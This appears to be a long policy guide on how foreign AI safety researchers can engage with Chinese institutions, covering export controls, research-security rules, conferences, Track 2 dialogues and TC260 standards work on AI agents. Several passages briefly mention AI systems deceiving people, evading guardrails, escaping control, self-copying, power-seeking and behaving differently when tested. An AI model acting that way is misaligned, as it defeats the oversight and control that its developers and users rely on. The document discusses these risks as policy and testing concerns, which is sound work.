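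Some of these institutes' partners are already on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added the model developer Zhipu and several related companies in January 2025. Huawei, a credited contributor to TC260's January guide, has been on the list since 2019, although a 2022 bureau rule authorizes the release of certain items to listed entities for standards work. Researchers have to check the Chinese Academy of Sciences institute by institute, because the academy's National Time Service Center was listed in September 2025 and that entry does not cover the whole academy.

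Other American lists have different effects. The Treasury's list of blocked persons is much stricter. Americans generally need a licence for any dealings with anyone on it, according to *Program and Events FAQ* (2025), guidance for event organizers at Harvard. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies mainly affects defence contracts. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to it in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*.

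### Research-security and foreign-influence rules

**United States.** Researchers who apply for federal grants have to disclose foreign posts and funding, including visiting fellowships in China. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federally funded projects, so a researcher's home university needs to check any paid post before the researcher signs. The Foreign Agents Registration Act exempts genuine academic and scientific work but not political activity, so someone who lobbies Congress for a proposal at a Chinese institute's request may have to register.

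**United Kingdom.** The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which opened on 1 July 2025, requires people to register when a foreign state directs them to influence British politics. A joint paper with Tsinghua would not normally require registration, but a Chinese ministry's request to brief British MPs could. A stricter tier covers almost any activity directed by a listed state, and only Russia and Iran were listed when the scheme opened. Britain also has export controls on technology. Universities can take difficult cases to the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team. Chinese researchers who want to work on sensitive subjects in Britain may also need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they apply for a visa.

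**European Union.** The 2021 regulation on dual-use exports is binding and covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It exempts basic research and information in the public domain. National authorities issue the licences, so a researcher in Munich applies to the German export office. In a non-binding 2024 recommendation on research security, the Council asked governments and universities to assess the risk of each partnership. In December 2023 the Commission proposed a directive on registering lobbying for governments outside the EU, which would take effect only through member states' national laws.

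### Example: sharing an unpublished test set

Suppose a researcher at an American university has written 300 questions that test whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, each with a reference answer from a virologist. The researcher wants to send the set to Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Before checking the law, researchers should have a biosecurity specialist from outside the project read the test set's questions and reference answers. The answers may give an attacker better instructions than any current model would, and the questions alone may reveal which steps are difficult. If the answers would help an attacker, sending them to China or anywhere else is unsafe, even with an export licence. A lesser danger is that the test set could leak into training data and stop working as a test.

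The university, a funder or a government institute may own part of the set, and the virologist may have contributed on condition that it stays private.

Because the researcher is keeping the set secret for safety reasons, it probably falls outside the export-control exclusion for published and fundamental research. Publishing it would solve the legal problem but increase the risk of misuse. The university's export office therefore has to classify the file. If it contains controlled technology for producing a pathogen, sending it to anyone in China needs a licence. If it doesn't, the sender can usually send it to an unlisted laboratory without a licence, unless they know of a weapons or military use. Sending it to BAAI would still need a licence. The sender has to screen every named recipient, and can't avoid the licence requirement by sending the file through Shanghai if they know it will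 go on to BAAI.

A researcher in London would follow British export rules, and one in Munich would follow EU rules. Both can require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items if there is a link to weapons of mass destruction. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still apply if the set contains unpublished American technology.

Emailing a file from abroad is probably not an activity "within the mainland" under China's law on overseas organizations, but a non-profit that sends staff to Shanghai to teach people how to use the file should arrange a filing. The results sent back carry a greater risk, because evidence that an unreleased Chinese model can help with biological weapons could easily count as data related to national security. The laboratory should clear the results internally before sending them, and the researcher shouldn't press for raw transcripts.

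Researchers often don't need to send the test questions to the laboratory. If the model's weights are public, the researcher can download them, run the test at home and publish the scores with a general account of the method. If the model is available only through the laboratory's servers, running the test sends every question to those servers, but the answer key stays with the researcher. For an unreleased model, the researcher can publish the scoring procedure with harmless sample questions and let the laboratory write the dangerous ones itself. The two sets of scores won't be strictly comparable, but this is a minor drawback.

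### The dispute over leakage

Critics of contact argue that safety research cannot be separated from work that makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, came partly from safety research and later made chatbots commercially useful. Developers can also use a test for dangerous skills to learn which skills a model lacks. If the US finding about BAAI is right, a method that makes its models more dependable could make a military system more dependable too. A laboratory's assurances offer limited protection, because Chinese law obliges organizations to assist state intelligence work, and nobody can take back a method once it is known. Beijing limits its own experts' travel because it has the same fear about what they might share.

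Foreign researchers have reason to make contact because a dangerous model can cause harm outside the country that built it. A Chinese model that anyone can download, and that helps someone make a pathogen, threatens people in Europe and America as much as in China, so better tests in Chinese laboratories protect foreigners too. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) argued that BAAI's listing on the US Entity List would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. BAAI said that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international safety dialogues (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). It also called the listing a mistake and demanded its removal (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*). The committee that manages the list can add a name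 by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

The public evidence is thin on both sides. The listing notice gives the bureau's conclusion about BAAI's defence work but not the evidence for it, and BAAI's open publications cannot show that it does no such work. The narrowing gap between the two countries' models also does little to settle whether contact is wise. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web. Supporters of contact can argue that Chinese laboratories have little left to learn from a foreign safety team, while opponents can argue that a small lead needs more protection.

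The two sides disagree less about particular materials than about contact in general. The leakage argument barely applies to an incident report form, or to a method for checking that an agent's shutdown function works, because these are just as useful when public. It is strong for a virologist's answer key, or for an unpublished technique that also makes models more capable, but the case for contact does not depend on sharing either of those.

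## Making first contact through conferences, expert dialogues and intermediary organizations

A foreign researcher who knows nobody in China should usually write first to an intermediary, most obviously Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that links Chinese and foreign safety researchers. Winter or early spring is the best time to write, because the World AI Conference (WAIC) brings most of the relevant institutes to Shanghai each July and its organizers need months to fill their panels. Expert dialogues offer longer conversations with more senior people, but the hosts choose who attends. Private experts can't join government talks, though they can supply ideas to people who do.

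| Way in | Who can use it | What it costs | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC's open sessions | Anyone who registers | A trip to Shanghai in July | Short conversations, and a sense of who works on what |
| A speaking slot at WAIC | People the organizers invite | Months of lead time, or a recorded video | A hearing from the organizing institute, sometimes press coverage in Chinese |
| Concordia AI | Anyone with relevant work | An email and a good summary | Advice and introductions |
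| World Internet Conference's AI committee | Members and invited experts | Unpaid drafting, and association with a body close to the CAC | Wording in an annual report |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Invited scientists and policy experts | Several days, and usually a public signature | A joint statement, sometimes a meeting with officials |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Invited American and Chinese experts | Years of attendance | Trust and shared vocabulary |
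| Asia Society's Track 1.5 talks | Senior figures from both countries | Mostly out of a newcomer's reach | A message to Party leaders |

### The World AI Conference

WAIC is a trade fair, a diplomatic event and a set of academic forums. Several ministries and Shanghai's government have hosted it together since 2018. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes public panels, closed-door meetings and conversations on the margins. Paul Triolo, who spoke on a panel about international cooperation, saw Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Tsinghua institute, researchers associated with Beijing-AISI, CAICT, TC260 and the major model developers in the same workshops and policy discussions. A newcomer would need weeks to visit them all separately.

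Smaller events are worth adding to the trip, because a stranger probably has a better chance of a proper conversation at a workshop than in an exhibition hall with more than 200 robotics companies. Ran Guo, another contributor, spent 9 to 19 July in Beijing and Shanghai and also attended the China Internet Conference and a Tongji University workshop on AI safety and security.

Three foreign researchers spoke about AI safety at a forum on 17 July 2026. According to 科技日报's *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (2026), the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was the forum's "guiding unit", the organizing committee of the World AI Conference (WAIC) was the host, and Shanghai AI Laboratory was the organizer. In Chinese event listings, a guiding unit lends its authority and the organizer does the practical work, so the laboratory is the one to contact about speaking.

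Yoshua Bengio, speaking by video, urged governments to treat AI misuse as a shared security problem. Jeff Wu, whom the newspaper described as an independent researcher, strongly favoured open-source AI but conceded that some knowledge becomes dangerous once it spreads widely. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge proposed that developers filter the most dangerous pandemic-related knowledge out of training data, because a model that has learned it can't easily forget it. He also proposed that cloud providers check users' identities and give only trusted people access to high-risk capabilities.

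Some speakers from China had similar concerns. Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University, said that patches and external guardrails fail once a model can reason, plan and use tools, because it can find gaps in them and strategically deceive people. But safety was only part of the programme. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, gave his keynote on why AI had improved much faster at programming than at scientific discovery.

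The article was one result of the forum. 科技日报, MOST's own newspaper, printed both of Mindermann's proposals in Chinese, with the reason for the first. Few foreign researchers could get such coverage by writing to the ministry. However, the article doesn't report any official's response, and MOST has only an indirect role in AI rules.

**The agent safety forum.** Two days later, a forum on frontier AI and agent safety brought together more than 20 experts from UN bodies, Chinese and foreign AI companies, think tanks and Chinese research institutes. Its three themes were monitoring frontier risks, handling agents that escape control, and managing risk from a global perspective. The organizers released five results, which CCTV said ranged from technical tools and grading standards to emergency plans and an overview of the industry. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), 科学网's reprint of the CCTV report,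 does not give the results' titles or name the host. Concordia AI is a plausible guess for the host, since it ran safety forums at WAIC in 2024 and 2025 and monitors frontier risks.

For a researcher choosing a forum, the theme matters more than how famous the speakers are. Someone with a method for checking an agent's shutdown function would have done better at this forum than at the science forum. Someone with ideas about open model weights would have found more to discuss on 17 July.

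Visitors to the same conference can form different impressions of Chinese policy. Triolo thought Chinese views on safety had changed greatly in a year. Alvin Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as security and control of information, and he found loss of control largely absent from company laboratories' priorities. The accounts are compatible, because Triolo wrote mostly about the safety institutes, and Graylin agreed that some of them were paying more attention to loss of control. A visitor who meets only safety researchers will probably overestimate how much the regulators share their concerns.

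American visitors should also expect to hear concerns about U.S. policy that they can't resolve. The request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Many of the people he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements.

### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI (安远AI) as a social enterprise. It says that it is independent and that no government or political group funds it. That statement doesn't identify the donors and clients who do, so researchers whose employers have rules on foreign money should ask who they are before accepting a fee or travel funding.

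Concordia AI's staff work in both Chinese and English and have links to foreign safety research. Tse has been affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization. Kwan Yee Ng helped write the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The British government invited Concordia AI to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023.

The organization's newsletter, AI Safety in China, covers new policies, papers and events, and its *State of AI Safety in China* reports survey the field at greater length. In 2025 the organization published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Newcomers can use these publications to find out who in China is working on a given problem.

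Concordia AI's standing with officials is harder to judge. It has no authority over rules, but it runs forums at a conference hosted by ministries, which requires official acceptance. Its working group with NTI on biological evaluations also required Chinese experts willing to take part. Neither proves that officials consult it when they draft regulations. Because it depends on official goodwill, it is probably a poor channel for public criticism of Chinese policy.

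Foreigners who rely on an intermediary's newsletter and introductions will mostly meet the experts it knows best. They may find others by checking TC260's drafting credits or CAICT's publications on the same subject.

Suppose a researcher in Munich has published a method for checking that an AI agent's shutdown function works. In January 2027, the researcher could email Concordia AI the paper with a two-page summary in Chinese, and ask only who in China is working on the tests for the mandatory agent standard. That question is easier to answer than a general request to "explore collaboration". By March, the researcher could ask whether a WAIC forum has room for a short talk and whether one or two people might meet separately.

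In Shanghai, the researcher should aim for a few half-hour meetings and ask what would make the method usable in China. Sending a revised version within a few weeks gives the Chinese contacts something to circulate. The standard is due around the end of 2027, so a researcher who waits until July to make contact will probably be too late to affect more than details. If nobody replies in January, the researcher could instead contact a Chinese co-author of an earlier paper or a speaker from the last forum.

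### The World Internet Conference's AI committee

The World Internet Conference, best known for its annual summit in Wuzhen, has closer links to the CAC than any other body a newcomer is likely to meet. Its first secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, was previously a deputy head of the regulator. The organization lists two bodies under the CAC among its founders: the China Internet Network Information Center and CNCERT, which helped draft the mandatory agent standard.

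Foreigners can contribute through the safety and governance programme that Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lead. People from the OECD, UNESCO and the University of Münster commented on the outline of its report on frontier AI risks at a discussion on 20 March 2026, as did staff from CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the model developer MiniMax. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, also spoke there as an adviser to the committee.

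The conference's representative promised that the drafters would work the suggestions into the outline. The committee planned to release the report at the 2026 Wuzhen summit, as the first of an annual series. If the committee keeps to this timetable, early spring is a good time for a foreign researcher to send Ó hÉigeartaigh or Zeng a paragraph on one risk, with evidence, which is more useful to drafters than a general offer of help.

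Taking part can harm a participant's reputation. China has used the Wuzhen summit to promote "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet within its borders, and foreign human rights groups have criticized the event. A university or funder may not want its name on the programme.

A foreign contributor could find out whether the report reaches the officials who write rules by asking the co-leads which CAC office receives it and whether anyone there has commented on it.

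### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring a small group of scientists and policy experts together for several days to agree on a public statement. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

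| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness agreements, safety assurance and research on verifying safety claims |
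| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that other countries can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |

The Chinese participants are unusually well placed. Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the former diplomat Fu Ying signed both the Beijing and Venice statements. Senior people from BAAI, ByteDance and Zhipu signed in Beijing. (BAAI and Zhipu are now on the US Entity List.)

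Organizers also arranged meetings with senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues. They reported that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the statement, but didn't name the officials. Such meetings provide better access than a conference panel, but they are weak evidence of influence, since an official can welcome a statement without intending to act on it. The participants had also agreed to discuss extreme risks beforehand, so their consensus is a poor guide to the views of Chinese experts who didn't attend.

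Contacts can become more valuable later. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, about eight months before he chaired the first meeting of WG9, the AI safety standards group. A foreign scientist who got to know him there now knows the head of the group that writes the tests.

Most but not all participants are well known. Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, signed the Oxford and Venice statements, as did members of the organizing team. A junior researcher can write to the Safe AI Forum with a paper on a subject the dialogues have already covered, such as how to verify a red line, or offer to help a participant prepare. Either approach is more likely to succeed than an unsolicited request for a seat.

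### Unofficial dialogues between Americans and Chinese

Track 2 talks involve only private experts, while Track 1.5 talks also include officials. The main advantage of both is that they can continue when governments stop talking. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have discussed AI and national security since 2019. Their dialogue continued even though the US and Chinese governments held no round of AI talks between May 2024 and September 2026.

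R. David Edelman has spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he discussed AI-enabled cyber and biological risks as shared concerns for the United States and China. Brookings and Tsinghua have also published a joint glossary of AI terms. The glossary is modest but useful, because even one term like *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", could cause a misunderstanding in an official meeting.

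The group is small and its members stay for years, so a newcomer is more likely to contribute a paper than to join. Brookings also runs public events, which are an easy way to find out what the participants need. Anyone could register to watch its online discussion on 23 November, announced in Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Useful contributions to the private talks are likely to concern national security, such as how to tell an AI accident from an attack, rather than topics like chatbot rules.

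The Asia Society, an American non-profit, runs a Track 1.5 dialogue with the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) reports that about 40 people attended the third meeting on 25 August 2026. The Chinese participants included scholars and central and local officials, and the Americans came from strategic and business circles. AI was one of several subjects they discussed.

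The day before the meeting, the American delegates saw Wang Huning, China's top political adviser and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. They told him that the two countries should guard against risks such as those from AI. Very few private visitors get closer to the leadership, but a meeting like this is suited to delivering a message of one or two sentences, not to discussing a test protocol. The International Department conducts the Party's foreign relations and does not write AI rules.

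Safety researchers will rarely be invited to expert dialogues themselves. They can brief someone who might be, or approach the Asia Society's China experts, who include Graylin and Triolo. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told Feng that workable proposals from such talks can reach decision-makers, but he was describing the purpose of the talks and gave no example of a proposal that had got through.

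Researchers from other countries have less to gain from either dialogue, because both are about US-China relations. IDAIS and the World Internet Conference's committee suit them better. Meeting in China or online avoids some of the travel permissions that Chinese experts may need.

### The government channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT, all of which shape domestic AI policy.

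The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and no second round of talks followed. But that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In May 2026 the Chinese and US governments agreed to resume talks on AI, and the first round took place in September as part of their trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the talks on 21 September. Five days later, after Xi's state visit, Xinhua announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel.

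Trade and finance officials have been more visible in this process than diplomats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has done most of the public explaining for the United States. 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) reports that a journalist asked China's foreign ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and at what level. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to an unnamed "competent department". An American with a proposal should therefore try the Treasury as well as the State Department.

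Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that Bessent first described the U.S.-China channel as a hotline for AI security incidents. 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) listed out-of-control agents among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to reach a common understanding. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether it would work in an emergency.

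It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xi and Donald Trump met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to involve humans in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement,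 and neither account mentions a separate AI session.

On 24 November, a Caixin photo caption still described the next round as set for November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as enough. The presidents are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The most obvious gap private experts can fill is defining which incidents are serious enough to report. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings, at an event there in October, suggested starting with limited information about worrying incidents, including cases already in public, before negotiating detailed duties to disclose. An expert could sort ten public incidents by severity and say which ones should trigger an alert, so that officials have concrete cases to argue over.

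At WAIC, Graylin heard a similar proposal for a common incident vocabulary, reporting form and thresholds for action. Its supporters pointed to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies even though they didn't trust each other. An AI agreement would depend more on honest reporting, because naval officers could see the other side's ships, while an AI developer may be the only one who knows that a model has misbehaved.

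Experts could also contribute testing methods. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan proposed technical exchanges on loss of control, on models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and on sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model during testing. Some of this work is already public, so experts could summarize it for both delegations without sharing sensitive material. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

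There is also a limit on the American side. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. An alert procedure that doesn't slow developers down therefore has a better chance than a proposal for joint limits on development.

Americans can send such work to their own delegation. Reaching the Chinese delegation is harder because Beijing has not said publicly which department handles questions about the dialogue. The most realistic route is through a Chinese expert who already advises a ministry, and Chan argued that the official dialogue gives the Chinese side a "green light" to engage. Researchers can also publish in Chinese. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

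### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is headquartered in Shanghai. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. According to Graylin and colleagues, it focuses on infrastructure and on building AI capacity in developing countries, and in his WAIC speech Xi offered those countries 5,000 training places over five years.

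Graylin thinks China intends the organization to compete with the UN's work on AI, but that the organization's actual agenda could complement that work. He recommends that Western countries seek observer status and take part in technical work on evaluation standards. In July he was still waiting for the organization's first substantive work programme.

A safety researcher in Brazil or Indonesia can already ask their government who represents it there. For a researcher in a country that hasn't joined, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is easier to enter. It drew more than 1,500 submissions before its first meeting in Geneva in July. Most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building capacity, so a proposal to train evaluators in developing countries might interest both.

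## Contributing to national standards through TC260

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes many of the technical requirements that Chinese regulators use to judge AI products. Researchers abroad can comment on its drafts but cannot join, although a company registered in China can, even if it is foreign-owned. Drafters settle much of a standard before the public sees it, so an idea is most likely to be adopted if it reaches one of them before then.

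### Who runs the committee and why companies follow its standards

A CAC deputy director chairs TC260, but the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to MIIT, does its daily work. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) identifies CESI as the committee's secretariat. The national standards administration approves the committee's projects and publishes the finished standards.

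CESI may be the most useful of these bodies for a foreigner to know. It is one of the three lead drafters of the mandatory standard for AI agents, and it is credited first in TC260's January 2026 draft guide on AI application security. According to the charter of the national committee on data standards, CESI also runs the secretariats of that committee and of SC42, a separate AI standards committee. A CESI engineer who likes a test method can therefore suggest it to more than one committee.

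By April 2026 TC260 had published over 400 national standards, on subjects from cryptography to identity checks, and was preparing more than 80 others. Companies follow them because a regulation usually creates a duty without specifying how to measure compliance. Internet-connected cameras are one example. In November 2025 the CAC proposed a security label for connected products. In March 2026 CESI published a draft guide with the requirements that testers would check, and within weeks a TC260 working group was considering a proposal to turn the guide into a national standard with three levels of security.

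China Briefing, a consultancy's news site, expects a TC260 draft on classifying AI applications to provide a common method for sorting them by risk, to which regulators could later attach binding duties. The safety tests behind chatbot registration developed in a similar way. If this happens again, the people who define the risk grades will also decide which products face the hardest tests.

The draft standard on generative AI mainly targeted objectionable content, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. A researcher who gives TC260 a better way to measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests should expect developers to use it on political questions too. A method for checking that an agent has stopped running carries much less of this risk.

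### From proposal to publication

| Stage | What happens | What a researcher abroad can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A ministry, company or institute suggests a standard, and a working group discusses it | Persuade a member to propose it |
| Drafting | A lead organization writes the text with other participants | Send the drafters evidence or a test method |
| Public draft | The working group votes to release the text, and TC260 invites comments | Comment in writing, preferably in Chinese |
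| Review | Committee members examine the revised text and vote | Nothing directly |
| Publication | The standards administration issues the standard | Try it out, and publish any problems for the next revision |

Outsiders who notice a project's title during the second stage can use the time before the third to prepare. For example, a draft method for assessing how mature an organization's AI security is was on the agenda for comment at WG9's first meeting, which SESEC (2026) attended at the turn of April. USITO, which represents American technology companies in China, reports in *TC260's Seven National Standards for Public Comments* (2026) that the public version came out almost five months later, on 26 August, with comments due by 25 October.

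TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides, which are not national standards and are produced much faster. On 31 March 2026 it opened a consultation on a guide to using agents like OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer. Comments closed on 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on cybersecurity standard practice* (2026). What appears to be the final version followed on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment* (2026). Three months is too short for a researcher who doesn't know the drafters to build a relationship with them. But a guide can be the first draft of a national standard, as happened with cameras, so a comment that arrives too late for the guide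 may still be useful for the standard.

### WG9 and who can join it

TC260 announced WG9, its AI safety group, on 20 March 2026 and assigned it to study existing AI safety standards, propose a system of new ones and write them. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the notice, an applicant for membership must be a company, university, research institute or other body that is registered in China and has legal personality. It must also work in a related field and accept TC260's articles of association and working-group rules.

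| Applicant | Can it join WG9? |
|---|---|
| An individual of any nationality | No |
| A university, company or non-profit abroad | No |
| The Chinese representative office of an overseas non-profit | Almost certainly not, because such offices generally lack legal personality |
| A foreign-invested company registered in China | Yes |
| A Sino-foreign university with its own legal personality, such as NYU Shanghai | Probably, if it works in the field |

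A foreigner who works for a member organization might represent it. The WG9 notice concerns organizations, but other Chinese committees also have individual members. These members typically need a fairly senior professional title, a post at a legal entity in China and their employer's recommendation, as in a 2026 call from the committee on surface chemical analysis. The conditions listed in that call do not mention nationality, but a visiting scholar without a Chinese employer would not qualify.

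Foreign-invested companies have had formal equality with domestic companies in standards work since November 2017, when the standards administration, the NDRC and the commerce ministry issued joint guidance. Their representatives can be members or observers of committees and working groups, with the usual rights and duties. They can help draft and translate standards, and can comment when a committee considers a project, circulates a draft or puts a standard into effect. The guidance excludes the Chinese branches of overseas companies. It also requires representatives to speak and write Chinese well, so a company's best safety researcher at headquarters may not qualify.

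Members can vote on whether a draft is ready for the public. At WG9's third meeting, on 18 July 2026, they voted on whether to release six documents on the safe use of AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health care, emergency management and government. This account comes from 每日新闻摘录, a news-digest page on Sina that is less reliable than SESEC's reports, but it is consistent with the credits of the January guide, which include state bodies or banks from five of the six fields.

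The 2017 guidance also requires foreign-invested companies to follow confidentiality rules, so an engineer at Siemens (China) may not be allowed to send an unpublished draft to a friend at a university. A researcher can still give the engineer a published method and a one-page explanation of the problem it solves, without asking for anything in return.

The group had 89 member organizations in April, when it discussed eight new proposals and five standards already in preparation. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that over 350 representatives of more than 200 organizations attended the second meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, and discussed 16 proposed standards. Either the group has grown quickly or it admitted guests. If it admitted guests, a foreign-invested company could reasonably ask to attend before applying for membership.

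The July meeting took place at Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, chairs WG9. The World AI Conference had opened in the same city the day before. The meeting was not open to foreign researchers at the conference, but many of its participants were probably nearby that week. If WG9 keeps the same calendar in 2027, a researcher could ask members in May whether they will be in Shanghai and have half an hour to meet.

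Membership is still a weak way to promote a safety idea. A foreign company has limited standing in the group and good reason to use it to reduce its own compliance costs, which a test for loss of control may increase. A researcher has a better chance with a member that already needs the test, such as a company that sells agents for factories and has to prove that it can stop those agents.

### The mandatory standard for AI agents

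The standard on basic security requirements for agent applications will bind companies within its scope. Its development so far shows that much happens before a public draft exists.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March to 3 April 2026 | WG9 discusses the CAC's proposal at its first meeting, with China Mobile leading the drafting |
| May 2026 | The CAC, NDRC and MIIT issue guidelines on agents |
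| June 2026 | The standards administration approves the project and allows 18 months for it |
| 18 July 2026 | WG9 reviews the drafters' progress |
| 29 July to 12 August 2026 | TC260 takes comments on a separate guide to how agents interact |
| Around the end of 2027 | The standard is due |

SESEC listed the subjects of the standard's main provisions in April, two months before the project received official approval. They include human intervention, emergency shutdown, how agents identify themselves, which system permissions and tools they can use, what data they collect, and how operators keep logs and monitor them. The standard covers agents on phones, computers and wearable devices, and in the cloud.

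人民邮电报, a telecommunications newspaper, reported in July that the drafters want to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test. The standard is also meant to provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical evaluation. A reliable test would therefore be more useful to the drafters than further arguments that agents are dangerous.

The disputes over how to define an agent, and over whether binding rules are premature, were already under way in April. The May guidelines define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, as quoted by the legal commentator Zhao Jingwu in Legal Daily. SESEC's description of the standard uses a different criterion, whether an application can call system or local tools to carry out a user's wishes. A chatbot whose only action is opening a calendar might meet SESEC's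 criterion but not the guidelines' definition. The drafters will have to settle such cases so that companies know whether they must comply.

Zhao notes that technical approaches, business models and the division of labour in the industry are still unsettled, so a detailed rule could quickly become outdated. It is also hard to say whether the model developer, the phone maker or the app operator should be responsible for stopping an agent. But he warns that agents can search for software flaws and write phishing emails without tiring, while defenders still depend on human labour. Waiting for the technology to settle is therefore risky too. A narrow requirement with a clear test, such as stopping every process an agent has started within a set time, would avoid much of the dispute.

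The standard may also leave out the agents that worry safety researchers most. 人民邮电报 says the standard focuses on products and services for the public, so it would apparently not cover agents that an AI company uses internally to write code or train its next model, even though these may have more computing power and fewer restrictions than consumer products. A comment on the standard is unlikely to change this, since the limit comes from the project's purpose. Proposing a separate guide for agents used internally would be more realistic.

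The drafters do not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. They will probably have to publish one by about the middle of 2027 to collect comments, revise the text and pass the review on time. The researcher in Munich who has a method for checking an agent's shutdown function therefore has a few months to reach one of the three lead drafters, CESI, China Mobile and CNCERT.

Related documents are also worth checking. TC260's data security group, WG8, is considering a standard on how agents process data, which would require two people to confirm certain high-impact operations. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) noted that the interaction guide echoes the mandatory project. The rules may soon extend beyond standards. According to Zhao, the Party's cyberspace commission recently issued a five-year plan that calls for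 better assessment and registration of agents. If the CAC introduces a registration system for agents, it will need tests, as it did for chatbots.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework lists the risks that TC260 thinks AI creates and suggests ways to deal with them. It is voluntary, and is neither a regulation nor a national standard. TC260 published the first version in September 2024, the second a year later and the third in 2026. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* also sets out general principles, including an "inclusive and prudent" approach to innovation, and gives advice to developers, service providers and users.

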